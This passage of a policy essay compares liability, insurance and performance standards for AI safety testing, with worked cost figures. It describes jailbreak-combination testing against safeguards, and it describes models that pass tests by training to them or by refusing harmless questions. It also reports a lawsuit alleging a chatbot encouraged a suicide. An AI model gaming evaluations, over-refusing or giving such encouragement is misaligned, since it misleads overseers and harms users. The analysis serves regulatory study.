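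The limit can also fail when attackers respond to the defence. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker sees how vulnerable a system is and then decides how many times to attack. In one example, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 and initially has a 75 per cent chance of success. Gordon and Loeb's formula, which assumes a single attack, gives a best budget of 1.7. Because the attacker can keep trying, the defender's cheapest policy is instead to spend 6.9, which lowers the chance of success per attempt below 10 per cent and makes attacking unprofitable.

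### Why it cannot be a minimum

Where the 37 per cent limit holds, a developer that spends more than that share of its expected loss is wasting money, but spending the full 37 per cent can also be wasteful. If each failure in the worked example did ten times as much harm, the expected loss would be $500 million and the best budget about $19 million, or 4 per cent. A law requiring 37 per cent would make the developer spend $184 million.

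Sometimes the best budget is zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where the potential loss is $400,000, extra protection is worth buying only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves.

The limit can also be too low, because Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own loss. In the worked example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm has an expected loss of $5 million, so its limit is $1.8 million, while the best budget for society is $10 million. Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses.

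### Making the developer pay

Liability makes the developer count harm to other people, because it has to compensate them. Under the law of negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, proposed a test for how much care is enough. The owner should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of an accident multiplied by the loss L:

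B < P·L

This is the stopping rule when it is applied to one more day of search and D includes harm to everybody. A court that knew the discovery curve would find a developer careless if it stopped after five days, but not if it searched for 50 days and missed the remaining eight failures.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The court needs to know only how much harm there was and what caused it, not the discovery curve. A company that had borne a tenth of the harm would bear all of it, and would choose on its own to search for 50 days instead of four or five.

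The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for some AI harms. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, argues that victims would struggle to prove negligence because they have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to the summary, current law doesn't count withholding the model as such a precaution. Ramakrishnan disputes this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anybody to use, and he sees no reason to treat a dangerous model differently.

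Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefit. For example, a freely downloadable model that is good at hacking might help defenders more than attackers, but its developer would pay for every attack and earn nothing from most of the defence. In the worked example, if a day of delay cost everybody three times what it cost the company, strict liability would make the company search 22 days too long.

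Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer that the developer was careless when a model does something that would plainly be wrong if a person did it, such as stealing or urging a user to commit suicide. This would make negligence easier for victims to prove while still letting a careful developer defend itself.

Liability can also discourage the search for risks that it is meant to encourage. A developer that finds a risk creates a record that lawyers can later use to show that it knew about the danger. That may expose the developer to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this problem, because juries could still award more against a company that knew.

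The length of a search has already become an issue in court. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Test records can therefore help a developer's defense as well as hurt it, so liability won't always reduce testing.

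### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it owns. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its maker, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and three safety programmes would reduce that chance by different amounts. The table adds the cost of each programme to the expected damage. For negligence, it assumes that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

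| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected total for society | For the developer, strict liability | For the developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

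Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better near bankruptcy, because extra care may free the developer from paying damages. In the table, this is enough to make the developer buy the advanced programme. He also thinks negligence gives it a significant incentive to buy the comprehensive one, but on his figures the incentive is too small, because that programme costs $200 million and a developer that spends nothing on safety expects to lose only $100 million. A rule that only makes the developer pay damages afterwards would not lead it to buy the comprehensive programme unless it also cared about its reputation or the victims.

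### Insurance and near misses

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced models, and to buy more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer to cover the model, and the insurer would lose its own money in a disaster.

Insurance needn't cover the whole loss. In Ramakrishnan's example, if premiums accurately reflect the risk under each safety programme, the comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest choice for a developer whose assets and insurance together exceed $37.5 billion, less than a fifth of the possible damage. But insurers would have to provide enough cover and be able to tell a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster from a 0.1 per cent one.

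For losses that exceed any insurance, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a weakness causes 1,000 minor incidents for every $200 billion disaster. If the developer could pay only $5 billion after the disaster, $195 billion would go unpaid. A court could make up the difference by adding $195 million to the damages for each minor incident. The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before it caused a disaster the developer couldn't fully pay for.

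Basing punitive damages on a disaster that hasn't happened would probably require legislation. American courts have no precedent for it, and they generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

In an online discussion of the summary, Weil conceded that the scheme would work poorly for disasters with few smaller incidents before them. A developer might also prevent the smaller incidents without making a disaster less likely. For example, a filter that blocked clumsy requests for weapons advice would save the company from embarrassment but might not stop an expert. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm also reduces the larger risk. Someone would still have to estimate how much that measure reduces the larger risk.

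### A probability nobody knows

The main objection to rules based on expected harm is that nobody knows the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose a failure would do $100 billion of damage, and one expert puts its probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a day of search costs $200,000 and at first removes about 5 per cent of the risk. The table shows the best budgets for these two estimates and a third, more pessimistic one. It uses Gordon and Loeb's exponential curve and their other family with β set to 1, where later days remove a smaller share of the remaining risk.

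| Chance of disaster | Expected loss | 37 per cent limit | Best budget, exponential curve | Best budget, slower curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $3.7 billion | $31 million | $196 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $37 million | $13 million | $16 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $370,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first two experts disagree by a factor of 100, which changes the budget from $13 million or more to nothing. If the developer believes the optimist and the pessimist is right, it skips a $13 million search that would have cut the expected loss from $100 million to $4 million. The opposite mistake wastes at most $13 million. A developer that finds both experts equally credible should average their probabilities, which gives about 1 in 2,000 and a budget of $10 million on the exponential curve.

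A developer can therefore make a sensible decision without knowing the probability of a disaster. A regulator or court has a harder task, because the developer can always hire an expert who gives a low estimate, and nobody can prove that estimate wrong. Even if the probability were 1 in 1,000 per model, there would be a 37 per cent chance of 1,000 comparable releases passing without a disaster. This uncertainty also affects every form of liability discussed here, because the court has to estimate the probability under negligence, the developer under strict liability, and the insurer under compulsory insurance.

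### Requiring a result

A performance standard avoids some of this difficulty because the regulator specifies a test result instead of estimating expected harm. FAR.AI proposed one such standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside its leaderboard of attack costs. Under the first version, a model's safeguards should prevent any known or easily found combination of common jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

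Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques in their tests, including role play, false claims of authority and text in code. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The standard covers only attacks that other developers already defend against with publicly described methods, such as filters on requests and replies and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Timm and colleagues say that failing shows a model's safeguards are worse than the state of the art, but that passing doesn't prove the model is secure.

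The developer can meet the standard however it likes, so it doesn't have to spend $10 million on search if a $1 million filter is good enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need more testing. Failing to meet the standard might also help a victim prove negligence, since it suggests that the developer left out a precaution its competitors had found practical.

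A regulator could instead require that finding a universal jailbreak with known tools cost an attacker at least a set amount, such as $100,000. The attacker's cost is closer to what deters criminals, but proving a minimum is expensive. By the rule of three, certifying a minimum of $100,000 takes about $300,000 of failed attacks on each model, and certifying $1 million takes about $3 million.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* would tie the required result to the danger, with stricter requirements for models that give more help with biology. Developers would report results separately for each way they offer a model, because safeguards may differ between platforms. The paper also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several measurements to show whether a model is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker.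 Under this approach, a start-up with a harmless model would have little to do, whereas a fixed minimum would require it to spend $10 million.

### Passing without being safe

A developer can train its model to pass the test. FAR.AI's method of combining jailbreaks could supply millions of examples for improving safeguards. A model trained on them might resist every combination on the list but remain open to other attacks, such as those that adapt to the model's replies, which the first version of the standard leaves out. As Kaur points out, a pass is evidence of safety only if the model's resistance extends beyond the prompts in the test. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and a regulator could add new secret ones for each test.

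The scoring rule can also reward the wrong changes. If a developer reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 80 to 70 per cent, just below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, it would no longer be counted, although it would still work on about 50 of the 72 requests in an area. A model could also pass by refusing harmless questions, so GovAI would have developers report how often they block those too.

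A developer could also exploit a rule based on attacker cost by raising its prices. Doubling the price of using its model would double the measured cost of an attack without any change in its safeguards. A regulator could avoid this by counting requests instead of dollars, as long as attackers can't get cheaper access elsewhere.

Attack costs also tend to fall as tools improve. If they halved every year, a model that cost $100,000 to break at release would cost $12,500 three years later. FAR.AI plans to update its standard, but a new version protects people only if developers have to retest models already in use. Developers can't recall models whose weights they have published, so those models would need a large safety margin at release.

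An attacker needs only one working combination, and a test that finds none can still miss many. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then by the rule of three up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million.

A developer can do much better against a fixed list by repairing whatever it finds. Majumdar and Chavan prove this for a list of N attacks, when each unrepaired attack has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round of testing. The developer has a probability of at least 1 − δ of having repaired the whole list after

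ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds. For 10,000 attacks, a 1 per cent chance of discovery and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 1,220 rounds. Doubling the length of the list adds only about 70. But the result assumes that every repair works and that no later training undoes it, and neither is certain for an AI model. If the list keeps growing, the developer can eventually block each particular attack and still have some open at every moment.

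For very rare harms, no affordable test can show that a model meets the standard. Kaur concludes that regulators should stop asking for larger test sets for these harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can sometimes help, because those answers are common enough for a test to measure.

A developer could also test safeguards separately. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. If two filters each miss one dangerous answer in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one dangerous answer in a million. About 3,000 trials of each filter without a miss would support this claim, whereas testing the whole system would take three million. But attackers look for requests that fool both filters, so a regulator would need evidence that the misses are independent.

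### Combining the rules

The rules differ mainly in who has to know what, and in how a developer can get round them:

| Rule | What somebody has to know | Easy way round it | Use against rare disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending or time | The regulator: how much testing each model needs | Relabel other work as testing, or run useless tests | Needs no probability, but may buy no protection |
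| Negligence | The court: what more care would have prevented | Avoid looking for risks | Weak once damages exceed assets |
| Strict liability | The developer: how likely and how large the harm is | Keep few assets in the company that releases the model | Weaker still once damages exceed assets |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer: how likely and how large the harm is | Find a lenient insurer | Better, up to the limit of the cover |
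| Performance standard | The regulator: which result is safe enough, and how to test for it | Train to the test | Good against known attacks, poor for events too rare to test |

Combining the two kinds of rule can make up for some of their weaknesses. For example, an insurer could base premiums on the results of a standard test, so that a developer would pay less for doing better than the minimum.

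Legal scholars disagree mainly over whether to rely more on liability or on regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for relying mainly on liability. He was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil still proposed combining strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. His plan lets developers and insurers use what they know about each model, but it depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check.

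Ramakrishnan now wants negligence law to operate alongside regulation before release, in which a government body or neutral experts would make sure that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks. Developers would have to let outsiders search for failures, so they could no longer protect themselves in court by not looking, which is one of the worst effects of liability.
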